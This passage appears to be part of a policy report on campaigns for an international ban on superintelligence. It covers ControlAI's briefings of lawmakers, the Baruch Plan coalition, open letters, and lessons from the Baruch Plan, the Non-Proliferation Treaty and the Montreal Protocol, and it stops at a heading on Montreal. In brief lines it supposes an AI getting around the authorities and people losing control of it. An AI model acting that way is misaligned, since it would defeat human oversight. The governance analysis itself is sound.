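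Between 80 and 85 per cent of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot now and then. García Martínez lost them when she used jargon or talked about scheming machines before explaining how the machines work. One staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Others were fatalistic and asked how a country that could not get suicide videos off the internet could manage AI. She agreed about the videos and said this was why governments should act before a technology is released. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any project that was too dangerous. Some suspected the company heads of hype, and she answered that Hinton had left Google to speak out and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same.

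In her second account, *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, García Martínez (2026) writes that she used to raise practical steps too late in her briefings. She now raises them much earlier, after a parliamentarian stopped her halfway through to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Lawmakers' reactions depended less on party than on whether they had studied computing or had worked on a problem that needs coordination, such as climate change, though she had expected Labour and Conservative members to differ. By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed a statement containing the word "extinction", although MPs and staffers had told her early on that nobody would.

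This is the best evidence that politicians will tolerate a message that the public ranks last, though it is weaker than it looks. Lawmakers who agree to spend 45 minutes on AI risk are probably more open to the subject than their colleagues. They could also sign the statement without believing that extinction is likely, because it only reports what scientists and company heads have said about extinction. The rest of the statement praises specialised AI, describes superintelligence as a danger to national and global security, and asks the UK to deliver the binding regulation it has promised for the most powerful systems. It does not mention a treaty.

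### How many signed, and how fast

By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had 125 supporters, 93 of them at Westminster, after more than 160 meetings. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a second author, gives the fullest count. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and they declare this as a conflict of interest. Outsiders can check the number of supporters, who took a public stance, but the numbers of meetings and refusals come from ControlAI alone.

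García Martínez reported in 2025 that one in three of the lawmakers she met had signed. A year later the rate was about one in two. The pitch may have improved, and signing is easier once colleagues have done it, but the two rates may not measure the same thing. The later rate, 48.5 per cent, excludes politicians who already supported the campaign when they met ControlAI or who signed without a meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so perhaps a third of the 125 supporters signed without a briefing to persuade them. Emails from constituents account for five to ten of these, by lgonza's estimate. The others may have followed their colleagues' example, as ControlAI hopes people will, or agreed all along.

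The assessment ranks ControlAI among the fastest campaigns of its kind in recent British politics. It compares ControlAI's 125 signatures in 16 months with those of Zero Hour, a climate campaign that gained about 45 parliamentarians a year. But many of ControlAI's supporters are peers or members of the devolved legislatures. Only about 47 are MPs, or 35 a year, the same rate as Zero Hour, which signed up 192 MPs in five and a half years. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in one year. In ControlAI's defence, MPs had been arguing about Europe and the climate for decades, while hardly any had heard of superintelligence. ControlAI also had only about three people working on Parliament.

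ControlAI has since taken the method abroad. One employee met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months. ControlAI (2026) says this work led to a series of hearings in the Canadian parliament, where Miotti and several other advocates testified. By May 2026 its staff had also briefed 18 members of the US Congress and aides in more than 90 congressional offices. It has begun the same work in Germany, and it puts the total across Britain, Canada, the United States and Germany at more than 300 lawmakers. In Washington, ControlAI asks for more than it first did in London. It advocates a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence and declines to support measures that do not address the extinction risk, such as a moratorium on data centres.

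### What a legislator's name is worth

The obvious objection is that these signatures are easy to give and do not bind ministers, who negotiate treaties. A backbencher can sign without defying the party or spending any money. Ministers hear mostly from industry. According to lgonza, disclosure records for the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025 show at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with industry and about one with ControlAI.

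In ControlAI's reply, García Martínez points out that politicians are polite to everyone, so a public signature is better evidence of their views than a friendly meeting. The larger claim is about what she calls common knowledge, meaning that lawmakers know about the danger and know that their colleagues do too. A member who might have felt foolish raising extinction alone can then raise it in a debate, and the campaign can ask for more the next time. ControlAI adds that governments will not make the sacrifices needed to stop superintelligence unless the people in them are convinced of the danger.

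Some supporters went further. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input and co-sponsored by eleven MPs from three parties, would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain and commit the government to seeking a ban everywhere else. ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation*. It defines superintelligence as AI able to seriously damage national security by neutralising or getting around the authorities.

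Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. They asked him to support the bill and to pursue an international treaty during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The letter asked for much more than the original statement did.

The government answered that the bill was not the right approach. It also rejected an emergency "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The bill was due for its second reading on 13 November. Bills from individual members rarely become law, and Mondaq thought it unlikely that this one would get much further. So far, the campaign has won over many legislators but has not changed the government's position.

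The Big Ask, one of the campaigns that lgonza studied, shows that non-binding signatures can still matter. Friends of the Earth launched it in 2005 to call for a climate law, and it persuaded 412 MPs, 64 per cent of the House of Commons, to sign a parliamentary motion. A climate bill appeared in the government's programme 18 months after the launch and became law in 2008. But some 200,000 people had also written to their MPs, and more than 100 organisations had joined the campaign. ControlAI's supporters make up about 7 per cent of the Commons, a share that a prime minister can ignore much more easily.

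### A dozen people around one president

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI starts from a problem ControlAI has run into, which is that legislators do not make treaties. Its president, Rufo Guerreschi, argues that a treaty signed by 100 countries would fail without the United States and China. He thinks Xi Jinping is unlikely to join a treaty led by anyone else and that Trump certainly would not, so the two would have to lead it together. Since Xi has repeatedly called for global governance of AI, Guerreschi concludes that persuading Trump matters most.

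The coalition therefore studies the people Trump might listen to. Its strategic memo of more than 350 pages draws on 517 articles and videos to profile over 15 of these people, including Vice President JD Vance, Sam Altman, Steve Bannon, Dario Amodei and Pope Leo XIV. The profiles cover each person's psychology and philosophy so that the coalition can start from what that person already believes. Guerreschi reports that most of them hold broadly humanist and religious values, are privately uneasy about an unlimited race to superintelligence, and could unite behind a treaty.

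Guerreschi's pitch to Trump himself appeals to vanity, money and fear. He argues that Trump would make the "Deal of the Century", protect America's economic lead, keep China from dominating AI and reduce the danger to his own family. He also promises Trump a legacy "worth 100 Nobel Peace Prizes" and the chance to finish what President Truman started. Truman's government presented the original plan to the United Nations on the day Trump was born.

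This approach differs from ControlAI's in how it tailors the message, as well as in scale. García Martínez chooses her examples to suit the listener but warns against changing the message, because people compare notes and stop trusting an advocate who tells them different things. The coalition's targets know one another, and some are rivals. An argument that Bannon likes because it restrains the technology companies might backfire if someone repeated it to Altman. Tailoring is safe as long as every version is true and ends in the same request. The coalition does at least make a consistent request, for a treaty that prevents both superintelligence and a worldwide dictatorship.

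Guerreschi is right that the president matters. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a Trump veto of an AI law would take 67 senators and 290 House members. Democrats won 56 Senate seats in the November 2026 elections. But a strategy that depends on one man can fail completely if he says no, and until he answers, the campaigners have few ways to tell whether they are making progress.

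Guerreschi reports that the coalition produced the memo, built an alliance of 10 organisations with more than 40 advisers, and held a "persuasion tour" of the United States in October 2025, but he does not claim to have changed anyone's mind. The coalition relied on $60,000 in grants and a lot of volunteer work.

Several of the coalition's targets have since said the kind of thing it hoped for. Bannon signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence, and Vance told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". Miotti gives both examples in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, and neither has any visible link to the coalition. If its profiles are accurate and these men were already worried, they may well have spoken out without its help.

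### Letters and testimony

Signing an open letter takes less work than either campaign, and governments are free to ignore it. In September 2025, as the UN General Assembly opened, more than 200 public figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable red lines", limits that nobody may cross, building on existing international frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) lists Hinton, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, among the signatories. Semafor also predicted that the United States and China would not slow down because of the letter. A deadline set by people outside government has no force, but it does make a failure to meet it easy to see. A month before this one, governments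 had not begun formal negotiations.

"Pacing the Frontier", an employees' letter on the speed of AI development, appeared in July 2026. By September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were also calling for "pacing". Miotti objects that pacing would still lead to superintelligence, only more slowly. According to Wiblin, Trump opposes the idea for the opposite reason.

Roughly 400 scientists published a letter on 13 October 2026 proposing an international body. They also wanted developers to keep frontier models physically disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. They argued that voluntary promises were not enough, a month after six American companies had made such promises at the White House.

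Two official moves that week came before the letter, so neither was a response to it. Virkkunen defended the EU's AI Act on the previous Friday. On the Sunday, the Trump administration lifted its block on American companies giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, according to CNA. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the White House later gave developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. That is a form of independent oversight, but not an international one.

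Altman and Amodei took their case directly to governments at the UN Security Council in September. Testimony there has an advantage over a letter because diplomats from the United States and China have to hear it. Amodei used the meeting to propose his narrow agreements, such as the bioweapons ban. The United States and China decided to hold talks that same month, and Guterres made his appeal two months later, but the timing alone does not show that the briefing led to either step.

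Warnings from company heads are persuasive because they go against, or appear to go against, the companies' commercial interest, and ControlAI's whole pitch relies on this. But company heads also sell the product, so the suspicion of hype that García Martínez met in Westminster applies even more to them. A narrow ban on bioweapons work would not affect their main business.

### Separating the campaigns from the incidents

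ControlAI had collected its 125 signatures by May 2026, and the Lords debates, the Canadian hearings and Sobel's amendment came earlier, so the Hugging Face break-in in July cannot have caused any of them. Other news may have helped, since worry was already spreading before the break-in. In April, members of a US congressional subcommittee met to discuss AI and ended up voicing fears of destruction, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Rep. Min's office, 2026). ControlAI had already briefed dozens of congressional offices, so its campaign may have contributed to their concern.

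The steps closest to a treaty all came after July. They include Sobel's bill, the letter to Burnham, and the bills to ban superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in late September. A Turkish news report, Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, attributes lawmakers' growing awareness to the Hugging Face incident in particular. Miotti wrote that lawmakers around the world woke up when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned in September with a warning that his colleagues believed superintelligence could kill everyone. As a campaigner, Miotti has reason to call the moment ripe, but he credited events even though he also had reason to credit his own briefings.

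The incidents probably made lawmakers want to act, while the campaign influenced what some of them proposed. Other American legislators responded to that summer's incidents with quite different bills. By December, three of these bills proposed a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. The bill that ControlAI drafted in Britain and the one it advised on in Washington both aim to make their governments seek a global ban, Mynet reports.

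ControlAI's influence was limited even on the American bill, which would also pause all training above 10²⁵ operations until a new government department had written safety rules. ControlAI wants to ban superintelligence but let other AI development continue. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that both versions of the bill went to committee.

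Public anger is another possible explanation. Americans were turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. A legislator could support limits on AI for these reasons without meeting an advocate. But these reasons would give the legislator little cause to want a treaty, because Congress or a state can deal with power bills and data centres by itself.

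A fair test of ControlAI's briefings would compare the legislators it had briefed with similar ones it had not yet briefed, and check which of them later spoke, signed or voted. lgonza's assessment instead compares ControlAI with other campaigns, which shows how quickly it recruits supporters but not what they would have done without it. The bills, the debates and the letter to Burnham are on the public record. There is only the campaigners' word for ControlAI's success rate, its role in bringing about the Canadian hearings, and everything the Baruch Plan coalition reports about its own work.

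## Nuclear weapons: the Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Baruch Plan of 1946, from which the present-day coalition took its name, won ten votes out of twelve in a United Nations commission but never took effect. The plan would have taken atomic weapons away from everyone. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 was less ambitious. It let the five countries that already had the bomb keep it, while all other members agreed not to build one. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted it together during the Cold War, and nearly every state has since joined.

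### From Bohr's warning to an official plan

Advocates of controlling nuclear weapons reached heads of government before anyone had built a bomb. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August. He warned both men of an arms race and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on control. According to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of these years written with AI in mind, Bohr thought he had made an impact on Roosevelt, but he had mainly led the president to see him as a possible security risk.

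By the end of 1945, after Hiroshima, many Americans expected the next major war to wipe out cities, and atomic scientists had formed groups to campaign for international control. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, came to support it because the bomb had not helped him bargain with the Soviets. In December Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly set it up a month later.

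Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that proposals which would normally look naive can become official policy when a technology is spectacular enough and the political order is already changing. They also find that much of the support was shallow or cynical and did not last.

The most detailed proposal came from a committee under Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority. Robert Oppenheimer led the experts who drafted it. They assumed inspections would not be enough, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own all uranium mining and refining and have a monopoly on every activity with a military use. With a licence, states could still do peaceful research and run power plants.

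Allowing only the Authority to run dangerous plants would have made the inspectors' job much simpler, because any such plant in other hands would have been a violation, whatever its owner intended. The Authority would also have spread its plants around the world in a "strategic balance", so that no single country could seize most of them if the scheme collapsed. The experts assumed they could "denature" nuclear fuel to make it useless for bombs, which is impossible.

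The United States would have handed over its bombs in the last stage, and the plan did not specify when the country would stop making new ones. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledges that governments would need considerable time to adopt the plan and more to carry it out. The negotiations broke down over the risks each side would have to take during that time.

### Baruch's changes

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch said he would not be a "messenger boy" for Acheson and Lilienthal. He changed their plan by leaving mining and refining to private industry, making a survey of uranium deposits an early step, and adding punishments for violations.

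Baruch told the Commission on 14 June 1946 that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" (Baruch, 1946, *The Baruch Plan*). Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a punishment. Baruch argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left no time for long debates. The delegates received the speech warmly, but Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that many of them privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

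Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the clause was also pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, up to and including war, and a veto at the United Nations would not stop them. But Baruch had told the American public that the clause was vital, which left him little room to give it up. In an AI treaty, a clause for punishing the United States or China would likewise add little to what other states could already do, and it would give both powers a reason to refuse to sign.

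### Which side moves first

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that put the steps in the opposite order.

| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps | An international authority surveys the world's uranium and takes control of it | States ban the production and use of atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The US disposes of them once controls and punishments are working | The US destroys them within three months of the treaty's entry into force |
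| Punishing violators | International penalties, with no veto | Each state's own laws |
| Security Council veto | Does not protect violators | Applies to all atomic matters |

Under either plan, the side that moved first could lose badly if the other side then withdrew. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, explained how the Soviets saw the sequence of steps in Baruch's plan. He wrote that Moscow had only two advantages in the negotiations, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the plan asked it to give up both before Washington decided whether to continue. If the talks then failed, the United States would still have its bombs and would also know where the Soviet mines and laboratories were.

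Gromyko's sequence shifted the risk to the United States, which would have scrapped its bombs while the Soviet Union could veto any attempt to check what it was building. American leaders also wanted the bomb to counter Soviet troops in Europe, because the United States was rapidly demobilizing its own forces, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history.

Breaking the process into small steps and matching each concession with another might have helped, but this was hard in 1946 because the two sides had such different things to give up. No one could say, for example, how many bombs the United States should give up in return for a map of Soviet uranium. Inspection was also dangerous for the Soviet Union, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have shown it what to bomb. Several American generals did argue for attacking the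 Soviet Union before it had atomic weapons.

An agreement between the United States and China on AI would have to solve the same problem. If American companies stopped their largest training runs before China opened its data centres to inspectors, they might lose their lead to a rival still training in secret. If China opened its data centres first, the United States would learn how much computing power China had and could carry on training. But both countries would be giving up similar things: chips, training runs and secrecy. Zaidi and Dafoe think the superpowers might have found a fair bargain more easily if they had been equally strong. Scher and colleagues put the gap between American and Chinese developers at around six months, which is closer to equality than the superpowers were in 1946.

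### Whether either side wanted agreement

The Commission adopted Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. It had failed by early 1947, although delegates debated it into 1948. The vote did not change the Soviet Union's position, and it tested its first bomb in August 1949.

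Historians still disagree about how sincere either government was. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, David Holloway examines cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. A scientific adviser had complained that Moscow seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November 1946 Molotov suggested adding permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, to the Soviet proposal, and Stalin approved. Despite this change, Holloway doubts that either man thought a deal was possible or even desirable. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

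Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the people who wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal plan sincerely believed in it, but that by mid-1946 the Truman administration had lost hope and kept negotiating for propaganda. The historian Shane Maddock has suggested that Baruch designed his version as propaganda from the start. Others attribute Baruch's changes to vanity, caution or a businessman's dislike of public ownership. Vladislav Zubok speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

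Historians have far more evidence about American decisions than Soviet ones. Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough to produce it. That seems right, because although Baruch's changes made the plan easier to refuse, a more tactful version would still have needed Stalin to let foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union.

The Americans also felt little urgency because they expected to keep their lead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Many officials expected the monopoly to last for many years, but it lasted four. A president who is confident of staying ahead in AI will likewise see little reason to bargain, and may be just as wrong about how long the lead will last.

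### The treaty of 1968

By the end of 1964 Britain, France and China had also tested atomic bombs. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union saw that more countries might follow and tacitly cooperated to prevent it. They had failed to agree on giving up their own weapons, but each had an interest in keeping the bomb from everyone else.

Frank Aiken, the foreign minister of Ireland, a small neutral country, first proposed the treaty to the UN General Assembly in 1958. He kept submitting new resolutions until the Assembly adopted one unanimously in 1961. It called for an agreement under which nuclear states would not hand over their weapons, or the information needed to make them, and other states would not make or acquire any. The resolution avoided the problem that sank the Baruch Plan, which superpower would disarm first, by setting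 no timetable for disarmament.

Serious negotiations on the treaty began in Geneva in 1965. The main obstacle was an American proposal for a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by several allies, including West Germany. The Soviet Union would not accept any German share in controlling nuclear weapons. In late 1966 the American and Soviet governments reached an understanding that the treaty would forbid nuclear states from transferring weapons, or control over them, to anyone, but would not cover American weapons that stayed under American control on allied soil. The United States dropped the fleet proposal, which had already been losing support.

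In August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts, but left the article on inspections blank because they could not yet agree on it. They filled the gap in January 1968 and presented a joint draft in March. By then, states without nuclear weapons had won several changes. The 1967 text had mentioned disarmament only in its preamble, but Article VI of the final treaty obliges every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards it. Mexico and others secured stronger wording on access to peaceful nuclear technology. Italy and West Germany had objected to a treaty of unlimited duration, and the drafters settled on 25 years, after which the parties would decide whether to extend it. They made it permanent in 1995. The non-nuclear states did not get a deadline for disarmament, or a promise in the treaty that nuclear states would never attack them.

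The Non-Proliferation Treaty was an uneven bargain. States without the bomb gave up the right to build one and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return they got help with nuclear power, a promise of talks on disarmament, and some assurance that their neighbours would not build a bomb either. That assurance probably mattered most to many of them, because it made them safer even if the superpowers never disarmed.

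On 1 July 1968, 62 states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, and Ireland was the first to ratify it. The treaty would enter into force once those three nuclear powers, its depositaries (the keepers of the official texts), and forty other signatories had ratified it. It entered into force in March 1970.

The NPT's minimum participation clause named only nuclear powers that already wanted the treaty. If it had required all five nuclear powers, the treaty could not have taken effect until France and China joined in 1992. An AI treaty could likewise name only leading states that have already agreed to join, though there may be none at present.

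### The states that held back

West Germany and Japan had the industry to build bombs, so the treaty would have been worth much less without them. Both worried that inspections would expose commercial secrets and put their civil nuclear industries at a disadvantage to those of the nuclear powers, which were exempt. West Germany signed in November 1969, weeks after Willy Brandt became chancellor and began to improve relations with the Soviet bloc. It ratified in 1975, once the IAEA had agreed to work alongside Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate. Japan signed in February 1970 and ratified in 1976, after it had secured inspection terms comparable to Euratom's. American military protection also made it easier for both countries to do without a bomb.

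In the Non-Proliferation Treaty's clearest successes with reluctant states, the other members let the treaty take effect without those states, kept negotiating about the details that bothered them, and changed how inspections worked without weakening the ban. AI companies would have similar fears about inspectors seeing their models and chips, and negotiators might be able to address those fears in much the same way.

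France and China stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than two decades. France announced in 1968 that it would not sign but would behave as if it had, while China denounced the treaty as a tool of the superpowers. Both joined in 1992, after the Cold War had ended and inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme. China was also trying to repair its reputation after the Tiananmen killings of 1989. Joining required little of either country, because the treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a device before 1967, so both could keep their arsenals.

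The Non-Proliferation Treaty's offer of peaceful nuclear technology did little to persuade governments that thought they needed a bomb to survive. India could not join as a nuclear-weapon state because it first tested a device in 1974, after the treaty's 1967 cutoff. It called the treaty discriminatory, and nothing the members offered made up for having a nuclear-armed China next door. Pakistan would not join without India. Israel has never confirmed that it has the bomb, and the United States stopped pressing it to sign after President Nixon and Golda Meir reached a private understanding in 1969.

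Treaty members tried to put states that stayed out at a disadvantage. After India's test, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed a group to restrict sales. But in 2008 the group exempted India at the urging of the United States, giving India access to much of the nuclear trade open to treaty members without requiring it to join. Measures against non-members work only while members care more about enforcing them than about better relations with the non-member.

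North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 at Soviet urging and left in 2003, after the United States had accused it of running a secret enrichment programme. It tested a bomb in 2006. Article X of the treaty allows a party to withdraw with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk, so a government can leave lawfully when it is ready to build a bomb.

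In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty helped keep the number down, but alliances, expense and American pressure also kept countries from building bombs, and the effects are hard to separate.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

The NPT appeals to politicians who want limits on AI. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, has called for a similar pact, and MIRI used the treaty as a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would build on current export controls to stop the most advanced chips from spreading. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* argues that non-proliferation combined with rules on use is the only multilateral approach to powerful military technologies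 with a strong precedent, though it may work less well for AI than it has for nuclear weapons.

Zaidi and Dafoe are cautious about comparing AI to nuclear weapons, for three reasons. Governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, whereas private companies build most AI and will probably keep advancing it whatever governments do. Everyone could see what the bomb had done to Hiroshima, but the evidence that an AI accident would be dangerous is theoretical and can sound far-fetched. Extra bombs add little once a country can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, while there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful.

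That last difference may matter most. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both saw a benefit in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They think a comparable AI agreement is unlikely until the great powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like. If they are right, advocates need to brief leaders on the danger and also describe a stopping point that both sides could accept.

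Private ownership looks like less of an obstacle. Baruch wanted to leave mining and refining to companies, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit private factories. The practical difficulty is that governments know less about frontier models than the companies they would regulate.

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that the NPT depends on a cartel that controls plutonium and enriched uranium, and that AI has no equivalent material. Chips come closest, but they are harder to control. Smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of Nvidia's best chips into China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. The commentary adds that a single crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually. It argues that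 standards bodies like the International Civil Aviation Organization are a better model.

This is a strong case against treating all AI as a weapon. It is weaker against a treaty that covers only superintelligence, because the commentary concedes that superintelligence might, though this is unproven, give its creator a sudden and lasting advantage. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) thinks a nuclear-style system could suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical assets that governments can monitor. Today's largest training runs fit that description.

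Chips are still harder to find than uranium because they give off no radiation, and a thief can copy a finished model, which has no nuclear parallel. Sastry and colleagues make both points, according to Hatz, although they support controls on chips. Another common objection is that the line between peaceful and dangerous uses is clear for nuclear technology but not for AI. Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* answers that most nuclear crises were disputes about where that line lay, and that states drew it by negotiating.

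The NPT has also survived several failures. Four countries outside it have nuclear weapons, but it still protects its members from dozens of others that might have built them. A treaty against superintelligence might not survive one failure. If MIRI is right that a superintelligence would endanger everyone wherever it was built, one country acting as North Korea did could defeat the treaty's purpose. Members might be able to stop such a country by denying it chips, but only while building a superintelligence takes a great many of them.

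For the same reason, advocates can borrow only part of the NPT's bargain. A treaty that let the United States and China keep the most advanced AI while everyone else abstained could reduce the number of states and groups able to misuse it. But it would do nothing about loss of control in the two countries most likely to build a superintelligence. Both would have to stop to address that danger, as Baruch and Gromyko each proposed for the bomb, and like the United States and the Soviet Union, they would have to agree on who goes first.

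## The ozone treaty and its trade rules

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, started with 24 countries in 1987. Every member of the United Nations later ratified it, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, a paper on conservation. No arms control treaty has been ratified as widely. Members threatened to stop trading the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out, and paid poorer countries to join.

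### From spray cans to the Vienna Convention

In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina published a theory about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. They argued that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Scientists had linked ozone loss to skin cancer three years earlier.

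Americans, who used nearly half the world's CFCs, quickly cut their demand for spray cans by more than half, as Sunstein (2007) recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*. In 1978 the US government banned CFCs in all but essential sprays, and neither the ban nor the drop in demand cost much.

In the first treaty, the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised to take "appropriate measures" to protect health and the environment (Czech Ministry of the Environment, 2025), but the treaty set no limits on CFCs. It was a framework convention, the kind of treaty Singapore has suggested for AI, so governments that disagreed about CFCs could join it and negotiate limits later.

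The argument might have lasted much longer if a 1985 paper had not reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 per cent since 1957. The "hole" soon covered an area the size of the United States and caught the public's attention. Serious negotiations began in December 1986 and took nine months.

### Why the United States led

Within the Reagan administration, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted strict controls, but the budget office doubted they were worth the money. The president's economic advisers then found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost. Sunstein reproduces the EPA's estimates, which also put the benefits above the costs.

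| | No controls | US acts alone | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the US (1985 dollars) | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Costs to the US | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

On these figures, the United States would gain about 65 times what it spent even if no other country acted. But acting alone would only delay the damage, because growing emissions elsewhere would destroy almost as much ozone by 2100 as if the United States had done nothing. The country therefore had a reason to cut CFCs whatever others did, and a separate reason to want a treaty. In the race-or-hold example, by contrast, a power that holds back alone is worse off.

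The EPA's total depends on cancer deaths as far ahead as 2165, so it gives a lot of weight to people who were not yet born. Sunstein grants that the agency may also have had an interest in making the treaty look good. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a commentary on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, objects that national totals are a poor guide to what politicians will do. The objection is fair, and the chemical industry's position probably mattered as much as those totals.

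DuPont, an American company, was the world's largest producer of CFCs. One of its executives had told the Senate that the ozone theory was "purely speculative", but in 1986 the company supported an international freeze on emissions. Sunstein finds its reasons unclear, but DuPont had made progress on safe substitutes, CFCs were not especially profitable, and it stood to do better than foreign rivals in a market for replacements. It also warned that an agreement had to cover as many countries as possible, or production would move to those that had not signed.

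Because the largest producer supported a treaty, American politicians had little to fear from supporting one too. In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask President Reagan for an immediate freeze on CFCs, a cut of at least half and their eventual elimination. American negotiators proposed a cut of 95 per cent.

### Why European states and Japan resisted

The European Community, led by Britain, France and Italy, wanted to freeze emissions and wait for better evidence. European officials accused the Americans of "scare-mongering". They also suspected that American companies had secretly developed substitutes and wanted a treaty to create customers for them.

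Europe had more to lose than the United States. It had not yet banned CFCs in spray cans, as the United States had, so a ban would have been a new expense. Industry warned that tens of thousands of jobs were at risk. Britain earned a lot of foreign currency from exporting CFCs, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest producers. European voters were less worried than American ones, so ministers heard mainly from the companies.

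Japan's narrower concern was CFC-113, a compound that its electronics firms used to clean circuit boards and for which they had no good replacement. Negotiators solved this by controlling the chemicals as a group and weighting each by how much ozone it destroys, as the Stimson Center describes in *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace*. Japan could keep using CFC-113 if it made larger cuts in other chemicals in the group. An AI treaty could similarly set a total limit and let members choose how to stay under it, but that freedom could not extend to any single training run that is dangerous by itself.

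Europe changed its position later. By 1990 ICI had realized that it too could sell substitutes, and the European Community was asking for a timetable to eliminate CFCs.

### What governments agreed in Montreal

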